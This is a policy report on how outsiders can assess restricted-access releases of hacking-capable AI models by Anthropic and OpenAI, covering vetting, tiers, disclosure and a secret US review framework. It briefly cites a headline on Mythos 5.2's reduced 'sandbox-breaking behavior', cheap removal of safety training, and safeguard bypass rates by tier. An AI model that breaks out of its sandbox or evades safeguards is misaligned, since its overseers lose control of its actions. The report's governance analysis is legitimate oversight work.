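# Assessing restricted access to AI models from outside: how much detail auditors and the public need

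## Restricted release of AI models and the claims made for it

In a restricted-access deployment, a developer makes an AI model available only to selected users because it judges general release too risky. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted access to models that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to its Claude Mythos models. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for its cybersecurity models. Everyone else has to rely on the developer's assurances that it admitted the right users, that nobody else can get in, and that it will notice misuse. Outsiders cannot try the model, read the contracts or inspect the usage logs, so how well they can judge those assurances depends on what the developer discloses and to whom.

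### Between open release and no release

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a company hosting a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse or shut the model down. A developer that releases the weights gives up these controls over downloaded copies. Safety training can also be undone cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. They also count independent auditing among the benefits of open weights, and restricting access removes much of that benefit.

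With ordinary paid access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells use of the model to almost anyone who pays and accepts the terms. A sceptic can buy an account and see how the model answers. With restricted access, the developer hosts the model in the same way but also decides which customers to accept; OpenAI tells applicants that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access. If a developer withholds a model altogether, it has no outside users to vet or monitor, and the remaining risks are theft of the weights and misuse by staff.

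The idea goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages. It published a small version in February, held back the largest for fear of misuse, and released that one openly in November. Toby Shevlane's "structured access" (2022) is closer to present practice. As Toh and Jain summarise it, the developer offers a model's capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its use policies, monitor use, and revoke access. They would also have independent public bodies decide which models belong in which access tier, since developers who assign their own tiers act quickly but without independent verification. In both of the 2026 programmes, the developer assigns the tier.

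### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, to use for finding and fixing flaws. The restricted model was a commercial product from the start, since participants would pay by volume after using up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, directly or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

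Anthropic announced on 2 June 2026, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that it was adding about 150 organisations to an initial group of roughly 50. The new organisations are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. The announcement did not name them. The names that circulated, including Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange and NATO, came from the Financial Times' unnamed sources, as relayed in SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*.

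A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Both are the same model. Anthropic (2026) describes them as "two configurations" in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Fable screens users' requests and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), passes certain ones on hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Mythos 5, in Anthropic's words, has "the safeguards lifted in some areas".

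Any Fable subscriber is therefore already sending text to the same weights that Mythos users reach. Screening software and account permissions keep the subscriber from using Mythos, so the claim that outsiders cannot use it is now largely a claim about how that software and those permissions are configured.

Anthropic tested another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, under three safeguard settings, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. The test had ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. With ordinary safeguards, the screening blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the settings for approved defenders, it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With those for approved "red teams", who simulate attacks, it blocked none and 34 succeeded. These are the developer's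 own figures on a small benchmark, but the gap between four and 34 is wide enough to show that what customers can do with the model depends heavily on which setting they get.

A US export-control directive interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. Fable was again available to everyone and Mythos, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, only to vetted partners. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful models. The merged programme has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Glasswing's members moved into Specialized, the least restricted tier, and did not need new approval for the models they already used.

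Anthropic launched the current version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers through a parallel one for the life sciences. Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan who are outside the verification programme can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). June's total of about 200 partners is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations now use Mythos in some form. A useful count would have to separate those that can put any question to the model from those that can only run it through a scanning tool.

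### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. TestingCatalog reported that by April the company was expanding it from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme was broader than Glasswing, which then admitted only organisations. As part of the April expansion, OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI has since continued to loosen the safeguards on its ordinary models for a wide group and to reserve specially trained models for a narrower one.

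Daybreak is OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described the access scheme as the suite's "governance model", meaning that it determines who may use what. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and advanced vulnerability research, and it came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

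GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Selected Red customers got it first, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI's help pages still required a separate approval for it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI puts the number of security professionals in Daybreak at "thousands". The April figure was also "thousands", so the public cannot tell how fast the programme has grown. It also cannot tell how many members have Red access.

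### Five claims

Neither company publishes its assurances as a list, but the case for both programmes depends on five claims:

1. The developer admits the right users.
2. Nobody else can get in.
3. Those who are in keep to the approved purpose.
4. The developer detects misuse and ends it.
5. The benefit justifies the restriction.

Whether the right users get access depends on the access policy, which sets out who may use the model and for what purposes, who decides, and how the developer refuses or withdraws access. The US government takes part in the review for Anthropic's Specialized tier, so explaining that policy is not entirely up to the company.

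Keeping everyone else out depends on security controls and partner arrangements. Security controls are the technical and organisational measures that block outsiders and detect misuse by those with access. Partner arrangements are the contracts and working terms with organisations that use, host or help run the model. When Glasswing grew, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software firm Exabeam, told SC Media that more partners mean more access-control problems and wider damage if the controls fail. People have already used Mythos Preview without authorisation, so the concern is a practical one.

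A customer's purpose is harder to observe than their identity. OpenAI forbids its Daybreak customers to resell access, to build it into services for their own clients, or to test any system without explicit permission from its owner. But a request to break into a server can read the same whether or not the owner agreed, and the customer holds the proof of permission. The developer's logs can show what someone asked the model to do, but often not whether that person had permission to do it.

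Detection in turn depends on records. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Eligible customers who already had a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers, may keep that agreement until Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. That system will run automated monitoring on data in the customer's own storage. The exception is reasonable on privacy grounds, but it probably leaves a reviewer with little to examine if a question about one of those customers comes up later.

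Anthropic and OpenAI both cite counts of flaws found as evidence that restricted release is beneficial. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says the number comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret, because news reports describe them in very different terms. CNA reported that GPT-6 Cyber helped produce working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, while The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, also described 948 "potential issues" with patches prepared.

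Outsiders can confirm some of these claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, through OpenBSD's public records. He found the March 2026 fix and saw that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but concluded that the caution was probably warranted in this case.

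Even a verified bug count shows only that giving the model to defenders was useful. There is less evidence on whether it was right to keep it from others. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It also expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within six to 12 months, or December 2026 at the earliest. If that forecast is right, restriction gives defenders a head start, but the case for it weakens as competitors catch up.

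### Who can check, and with what evidence

The public, independent auditors and regulators might each test these claims. The public includes journalists, researchers, and the many firms that run software that Mythos might be used to attack. An independent auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims against evidence and reports a conclusion. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the developer.

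Public disclosure is information that anyone can read, such as a system card. Confidential disclosure goes to an auditor or regulator who must keep it secret, and it suits material that would help an attacker, such as the rules a monitoring system uses to flag accounts. Some information reaches neither the public nor a reviewer, either because the developer withholds it or because the developer never had it, as with prompts that stay in a customer's storage.

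There are options between publishing a fact and hiding it. When Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, many of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it published a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to release the details once a fix was in place. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and in practice any change to the document produces a different code. The hash gave readers nothing they could use in an attack, but it will let them check that the text Anthropic releases is the text it held in April.

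The kind of evidence matters as much as who sees it. Design evidence shows that a control exists and is suited to its purpose. If a pharmacy keeps its morphine in a locked cabinet, an inspector can get this evidence by examining the cabinet, trying the lock and reading the rule on who holds the key. The pharmacy would pass this inspection even if staff left the key in the cabinet every weekend. To learn whether the control worked in practice over a stated period, the inspector needs operating evidence. She can get it by going through the register for the past six months, counting the ampoules against it and asking what the staff did on the day two were missing.

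Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about access is design evidence, such as descriptions of tiers. Another example is OpenAI's rule, reported in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, that individual Daybreak users must have hardware security keys from 1 September. The rule is sensible, but it does not show how many accounts complied.

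Published operating figures can also be hard to interpret without the underlying material. Anthropic says that in early testing across its own products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Those blocks are part of what restricts public access to Mythos. The number of blocks would fall whether the screening had become more accurate or more lax, and a reader of the announcement cannot tell which happened. An auditor could start by reading a sample of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked and Fable 5.2 answers.

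## Access policies: who is admitted, for what use, and on whose decision

An outsider cannot judge whether a developer admitted the right users without knowing whom it meant to admit, which the access policy should state. A complete policy has eight parts, and each part the developer withholds leaves outsiders unable to make a particular check.

| Part of the policy | What an outsider can work out if it is public | What stays unknown if it is not |
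| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility criteria | Whether a known user belongs in the programme, and whom the rules shut out | Whether a surprising admission was a mistake, a favour or normal policy |
| Evidence of identity and purpose | What an impostor would have to fake | Whether "vetted" means an inspection or a ticked box |
| Who decides | Whether the deciders have a commercial or political interest in the answer | Who answers for a bad admission |
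| Permitted uses | Whether a reported use broke the rules | Whether an alarming use was misuse or approved work |
| Levels of access | How much each group of users can do with the model | How many of "200 partners" have the fewest safeguards |
| Periodic review | How old the checks on a current user may be | Whether anyone looks again after a member changes owner |
| Withdrawal | What conduct ends access, and how quickly | Whether a member who breaks the rules is removed or only warned |
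| Appeal | Who re-examines a refusal, and on what grounds | Whether a wrongly refused applicant has any remedy |

Anthropic and OpenAI have published a fair amount about eligibility, permitted uses and levels of access, but much less about how they compare applicants and what a refused applicant can do.

### OpenAI's application form and help pages

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company vets people because a request to find vulnerabilities may not show whether the user means to fix or exploit them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the approach as a shift away from restricting what models do and towards verifying who uses them. The scheme's safety therefore depends heavily on how good the vetting is.

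An organisation applies to OpenAI through an online form, in which it identifies itself, names a contact person, describes its relationship with OpenAI and explains how it intends to use the models. The person who signs declares that the answers are accurate and promises to report any change in writing. They must also show a government-issued ID and give basic details of the business. A false or misleading answer is a material breach of contract. Persona, an identity-verification company, does part of the checking, and OpenAI says that Persona emails the organisation's contact after the form is submitted. The first question on the current form, *Request Daybreak Access*, is whether the applicant is a government body or is working for one.

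An outsider can tell from this roughly what an impostor would need: an identity document, a plausible company and a plausible account of its security work. The ID check tests the document, but it is less clear how OpenAI checks the account of the work. It might ask a penetration-testing firm (which clients hire to attack their systems) for a client's written permission, or it might take the firm's word. On the form, OpenAI says only that applicants must be willing to supply more information, before and after they get access. It also concedes there that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

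The question about the applicant's relationship with OpenAI may only help staff find the right account, or it may mean that existing customers have an advantage. OpenAI's statement that a purchase alone does not guarantee access doesn't rule out such an advantage.

Individuals face more exact requirements. Before they can start the identity check, they must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, turn on stricter login protections and register a physical security key. OpenAI lists two models of key that do not qualify. Meeting every requirement does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says the access a person or organisation gets depends on "factors such as" identity and trust verification, risk considerations, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem.

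OpenAI gives no weights for these factors, and "such as" leaves room for others. For example, a freelance tester in Nairobi with a clean record and a few small clients would look better on risk than a large American software vendor that suffered a serious breach last year, but the vendor would look better on its ability to help others. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of them would get in first, or whether "risk considerations" include the applicant's country. In its troubleshooting advice, OpenAI says that Daybreak is unavailable in some regions but does not name them.

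In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) had promised "clear, objective criteria" and mechanisms that would avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". An identity check fits that description, since a passport either matches its holder or does not, but whether an applicant can strengthen the ecosystem is a matter of judgement. The contract terms on the form also allow OpenAI to suspend or end access without a refund, in its "sole discretion", whenever it thinks this necessary to protect its services or its business. A customer who met every published criterion could therefore lose access and have little basis in the contract for a challenge, although such clauses are common and OpenAI may need to cut off a dangerous account within minutes.

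Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks, is for approved businesses. Individuals cannot apply, but OpenAI says some may have access "as an exception". It does not say how many there are or who approved them, although its staff used the most discretion in these cases.

The rules also change without a public record. In June, OpenAI told organisations to use their Trusted Access account only for internal security work and not to run customer-facing products from it. By the end of November, OpenAI allowed both on one account, provided that the customer enabled Daybreak only for internal projects and users. The change may be sensible, because large companies often have one account for everything. But OpenAI made it by editing a help page, so only a reader who had kept the June copy would notice. An auditor checking whether a July admission followed the rules needs the July rules, which a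 dated list of changes would supply.

OpenAI says that someone who fails the identity check may sometimes try again, but if the account remains ineligible, support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Members who lose access because their security settings lapsed get more information, since the notice identifies the requirement they no longer meet. They can correct the problem and reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI's help pages describe no appeal in which a second person reviews the first decision. Reapplying repeats the same process, so an applicant who was misjudged the first time will probably fail again.

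OpenAI has disclosed one failure of its own vetting. It says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised to their owners for the disruption and invited them to reapply under current requirements. It did not say how many accounts were affected, how long the problem had lasted or, most important for anyone outside the programme, whether the faulty process had let in people who should have failed.

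### Why Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners

Anthropic picked its first Glasswing partners itself. In April, the only way to apply for Mythos Preview that it mentioned was a separate programme for maintainers of open-source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, and in June Anthropic was still working on a formal programme for deciding who would get its less restricted models.

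In April, Anthropic explained its choice of partners by saying that their systems made up a very large portion of the world's "shared cyberattack surface", the software that attackers can reach and that many organisations have in common. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wanted to include industries that the first group had hardly covered, and many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not specify those requirements, so readers cannot tell whether partners filled in a questionnaire or underwent an inspection.

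These reasons explain why some organisations were admitted but do little to explain why others were not. Far more than 200 organisations maintain code whose failure could be catastrophic. The figure of 100 million is more useful because outsiders can dispute it. It favours vendors with customers worldwide. An attack on Denmark's power grid would be a disaster for the country but could not reach 100 million people, because Denmark has only about six million. Anthropic may have allowed for such cases, since it said "most partners". But it did not publish the new partners' names or its estimation method, so nobody else can redo the calculation or see who was admitted on other grounds.

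Since October the criteria have been clearer. According to Help Net Security, the Defense tier is open to security teams at businesses, nonprofits, universities and government bodies that protect systems they own or maintain. Anthropic may also admit critical infrastructure companies, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers who have reported vulnerabilities before. Applicants must be paying customers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The Red Team tier is open to in-house and government teams and security-testing firms, but currently excludes individual researchers. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applicants within a few days. Red Team reviews may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations get Defense access while they wait. Applicants can check these times against the dates they applied and heard back.

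The top tier, Specialized Access, is harder to assess because its published description is an unreliable guide to who is in it. Help Net Security describes the tier as reserved for a limited group of organisations authorised to test high-risk systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfer networks. But it also took in Glasswing's members, whom Anthropic had chosen in April and June for the importance of their code, and some of them may not test such systems at all. The transfer was not careless, since these members had passed an earlier review.

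### Why counts need denominators

Both companies publish totals, and OpenAI also publishes examples. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models. Few people would object to any of these. OpenAI would have no reason to announce any questionable users, so examples chosen by the developer are weak evidence about who else has access.

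The total number of organisations admitted to a programme does not show how selective it was. Suppose that two programmes each report 200 member organisations. Programme A had 210 applicants and refused ten, a refusal rate of just under 5%. Programme B had 2,000 applicants and refused 1,800, or 90%. An outsider who saw only the totals would think the programmes were alike. The refusal rates show that B was far more selective, so its criteria, whatever they were, affected many more organisations.

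The rates do not show that B vets applicants better. A may have published strict criteria that deterred unqualified organisations from applying. B may have refused 1,700 suitable organisations because it lacked the staff or computing power to serve them.

A developer with a high refusal rate may still admit more impostors. If four of developer A's applicants were impostors and A caught three, one got in. If 100 of developer B's applicants were impostors and B caught 95, five got in. B caught a larger share, 95% against 75%, but has five times as many impostors among its 200 members. Developers cannot publish the number of impostors they admitted because they do not know it. An auditor could estimate it by rechecking a sample of members.

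A refusal rate needs a definition of what counts as an application. OpenAI stops individuals who lack a paid plan or a security key before they reach the identity check, so the rate would exclude them if it counted applications only from that check onwards. Someone who fails and tries twice more could count as one applicant or as three applications. An organisation that unsuccessfully lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos in May may never have filed an application.

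A report every six months could settle most of this if the developer gave the following figures separately for each level of access:

- applications, including those that ended at an early check, with invited organisations counted apart
- approvals, and the number of members at the start and end of the period
- refusals by reason, such as a failed identity check, an unsuitable use, an excluded region or a lack of capacity
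- withdrawals by reason, with misuse kept apart from lapsed security settings and from the developer's own errors
- time to decision, both the median and the slowest tenth
- the spread by sector and country, for applicants as well as members
- requests to reconsider a decision, and how many of them succeeded

Outsiders would learn the most from a count of refusals by reason. If B refused 1,700 applicants for lack of capacity, the main complaint against it is that it is too small, but if they failed identity checks, B is under attack or its checks are faulty. The spread of applicants also matters, because a list of members leaves out everyone who applied and was refused. June's Glasswing expansion covered more than 15 countries, which could reflect wide interest and narrow selection, or narrow interest and wide selection.

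Some figures will stay ambiguous. If a programme reports that it withdrew no one's access for misuse, its members could be honest or it could be failing to detect misuse. A developer would also have to merge very small groups, because an entry such as "one power company in Iceland" would identify the company. But an attacker could not learn how the checks work from such coarse totals, so security is a poor reason for withholding them.

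### The case against selection by the developer

Complaints that developers choose their own outside users predate Mythos. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, looked at researchers who wanted to study models whose weights were not public. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, they reviewed the policies and access programmes of OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, and interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. They concluded that the developers were gatekeepers who could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. Outside experts who tested models before release mostly worked on risks the developer already cared about, such as biosecurity at Anthropic and Inflection.

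Harrington and Vermeulen reported concerns that selection might be too poorly resourced or too opaque to earn trust. Researchers who probed a model for weaknesses also risked having their accounts suspended, and few developers had an adequate appeals process. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended fast-track appeals for researchers and asked policymakers to create an access programme with an independent mediator. They interviewed people on the applicants' side, so the study is better evidence of how the programmes looked to researchers than of why developers decided as they did. It also describes programmes as they stood in 2024, when researchers mostly wanted access to scrutinise the models.

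In 2026 the developers are also distributing a means of defence, since a bank that had Mythos in April could search its software for vulnerabilities months before a bank that did not. Critics object that two private companies decide who gets this advantage and need not explain their choices. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), prompted by an OpenAI model for the life sciences, the Digital Rights Foundation asked who defines a "legitimate" user and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. Both companies also have a commercial conflict of interest, because they sell tools that find and fix vulnerabilities and decide on applications from security vendors that may compete with those tools. OpenAI accepts part of the objection, and wrote in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend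 themselves".

Supporters of the practice can reply that published criteria help impostors learn what to pretend to be, and that in April there was no time for a public process. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within a year, and choosing partners by judgement got Mythos to defenders quickly. By June, Anthropic reported, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

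Concern about impostors justifies secrecy about how a company checks applicants, but not about the criteria they must meet. A passport office publishes the list of documents applicants need but not how its clerks detect forgeries. OpenAI already does the same with individuals, publishing its security-key rule in detail but not how its identity check works. Anthropic's criterion for lone researchers, a record of reported vulnerabilities, is also fairly safe to publish. To meet it, an impostor would have to find and report real flaws, which takes skill and time, or pass off someone else's record as their own. Anthropic can keep secret how it would detect a borrowed record.

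The worry about publishing access criteria is more justified when a criterion is easy to fake. If OpenAI published examples of use descriptions it had accepted, impostors would copy them. A developer could reasonably publish the broad categories of acceptable use and show its detailed scoring only to an auditor.

Developers use some criteria, such as the number of people an attack would affect or an applicant's ability to strengthen the ecosystem, mainly to decide which honest applicants get access first. These criteria do little to catch impostors. If a developer published how much weight it gives them, some applicants would exaggerate, but an attacker would learn very little about how to get past the checks. The case for secrecy is therefore weakest for these criteria, which are the ones the fairness complaint is mostly about.

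The need for speed was a good reason not to consult on criteria in April, because weeks of consultation would have left some of those 10,000 flaws undiscovered for longer. Nobody knows whether a different 50 partners would have found more. But speed does not justify silence afterwards, since a developer can record its reasons as it decides and publish them once the rush is over. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it described what its partners had in common but did not explain how it had ranked them against the organisations still waiting.

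An outside body could make these choices, or at least write the rules for them. Toh and Jain want a standards body to publish the criteria, required evidence and conditions for each tier of access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector might be the ideal home for large projects like Glasswing. Six months later it merged Glasswing into its own verification programme. An independent body would have no products to sell to applicants, though it would probably be slower, and it too would have to keep its checking methods confidential. Anthropic already shares the review of applicants for its Specialized tier with an outside party, the US government.

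## Government decisions on access and the secrecy around them

Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners itself in April. For part of June, US agencies decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI had reportedly agreed to let the government vet the first users of GPT-5.6. To understand who gets a restricted model and why, an outsider therefore needs the government's rules as well as the developer's. The White House finished its rules by 1 August and has refused to publish them.

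### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), so anyone can check summaries against it. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

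The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to select "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), pointed out that the final decision on coverage belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking ability, but it publishes far less of its work than NIST does.

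Some summaries misstate when the 30 days of early government access fall. Breaking Defense (2026) put them "prior to publication", but the order puts them before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which can be much earlier. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and the government uses all 30 days, trusted partners get it on 31 March. If they then have it to themselves for six weeks, the public gets it on 12 May. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. The difference matters most for a model like Mythos 5, which its developer does not plan to release to the public at all. The order places the review before the first outside customer gets such a model, while a review tied to publication would never happen.

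Nothing in the order compels a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Breaking Defense wrote that there is "no opting-out of the NSA oversight", which is right in that the NSA must build its benchmark whatever developers do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to identify the risks.

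The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmark. It does not require secrecy for the framework, so the administration's decision in August to withhold that text was a separate one.

### The June shutdown and the GPT-5.6 rollout

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. These details come from the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records. It alleges that BIS relied on an export-control power never before used to control access to an AI model. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access, but it doesn't mention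 the 90-minute deadline.

BIS lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, calls this a 19-day shutdown in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), a count that includes both the first and last days. The government let some trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 before then, so the shutdown was shorter for them. It has not published who they were or how it chose them.

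The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government. It makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but does not know it at first hand. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed the same day, repeats the claim without that qualification and cites a CNBC report of 26 June. De Mooy identifies the model as GPT-5.6 and puts the restricted rollout at two weeks.

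De Mooy also wrote in August that "roughly 100 organizations" had access under unpublished criteria. It is unclear where the figure comes from and whether it covers GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 or both. The figure cannot include every organization with access to a restricted model, because Anthropic alone had announced about 200 Glasswing partners by then.

In October, the government had to list the records it was withholding from Protect Democracy, and the list provided better evidence that officials were approving individual users. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), 28 of the records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The approvals therefore began at least five weeks before the framework was complete.

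The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. This suggests that developers propose customers and officials approve them. Outsiders cannot tell how many names officials rejected. If officials approved every name, the developers effectively chose the partners, and the government's approval adds little evidence that the right users got access.

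De Mooy thinks the companies probably decided that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. This is a guess about their motives, but any developer now considering declining a voluntary review knows what happened to Anthropic in June.

### The decision not to publish the framework

On 4 August, White House officials briefed a selected group of companies on the finished framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them. At first, only unnamed people said the text would stay private. They included three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and an official who reportedly told journalists that documents could be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government put the decision on the record in October,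 when it formally refused to release the text.

Public accounts of the framework's contents still rely on unnamed sources. According to Axios' account, which Protect Democracy's memorandum relays, the framework defines covered models as closed-source ones whose capabilities are advanced and might endanger national security. Neither part of that definition is clear. Open-source models are exempt. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs access to it and restricts its own employees from using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

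Some of this goes beyond the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities and does not require a developer to deny its own staff access. The account may also be out of date, because a day after it appeared, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the exemption for open models was being reconsidered.

The review also raises security questions. The Congressional Research Service noted that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Anyone assessing whether outsiders can gain access to a restricted model would therefore need to know how the government protects its own access during those 30 days, as well as how the developer protects everyone else's.

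Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor, a news site, reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. In September more than 25 organisations, from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the text. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, they argued that secrecy could entrench the largest developers while leaving open-source developers uninformed.

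De Mooy suggests that the government could reward participation by letting companies say that their models had completed the review. Without the framework, a reader of such a statement could not tell whether officials had tested only what the model can do or had also checked who would be able to use it.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release. She judges the process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it.

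| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the public knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, a standard of evidence, and the NSA Director's procedure | The benchmark concerns advanced cyber capabilities; the threshold is secret |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, then release by default unless the government invokes a defined legal power | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; nothing on extensions or expiry |
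| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | Published criteria for approved organisations | Developers and the government select partners together; no criteria |
| What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority | No appeal in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |
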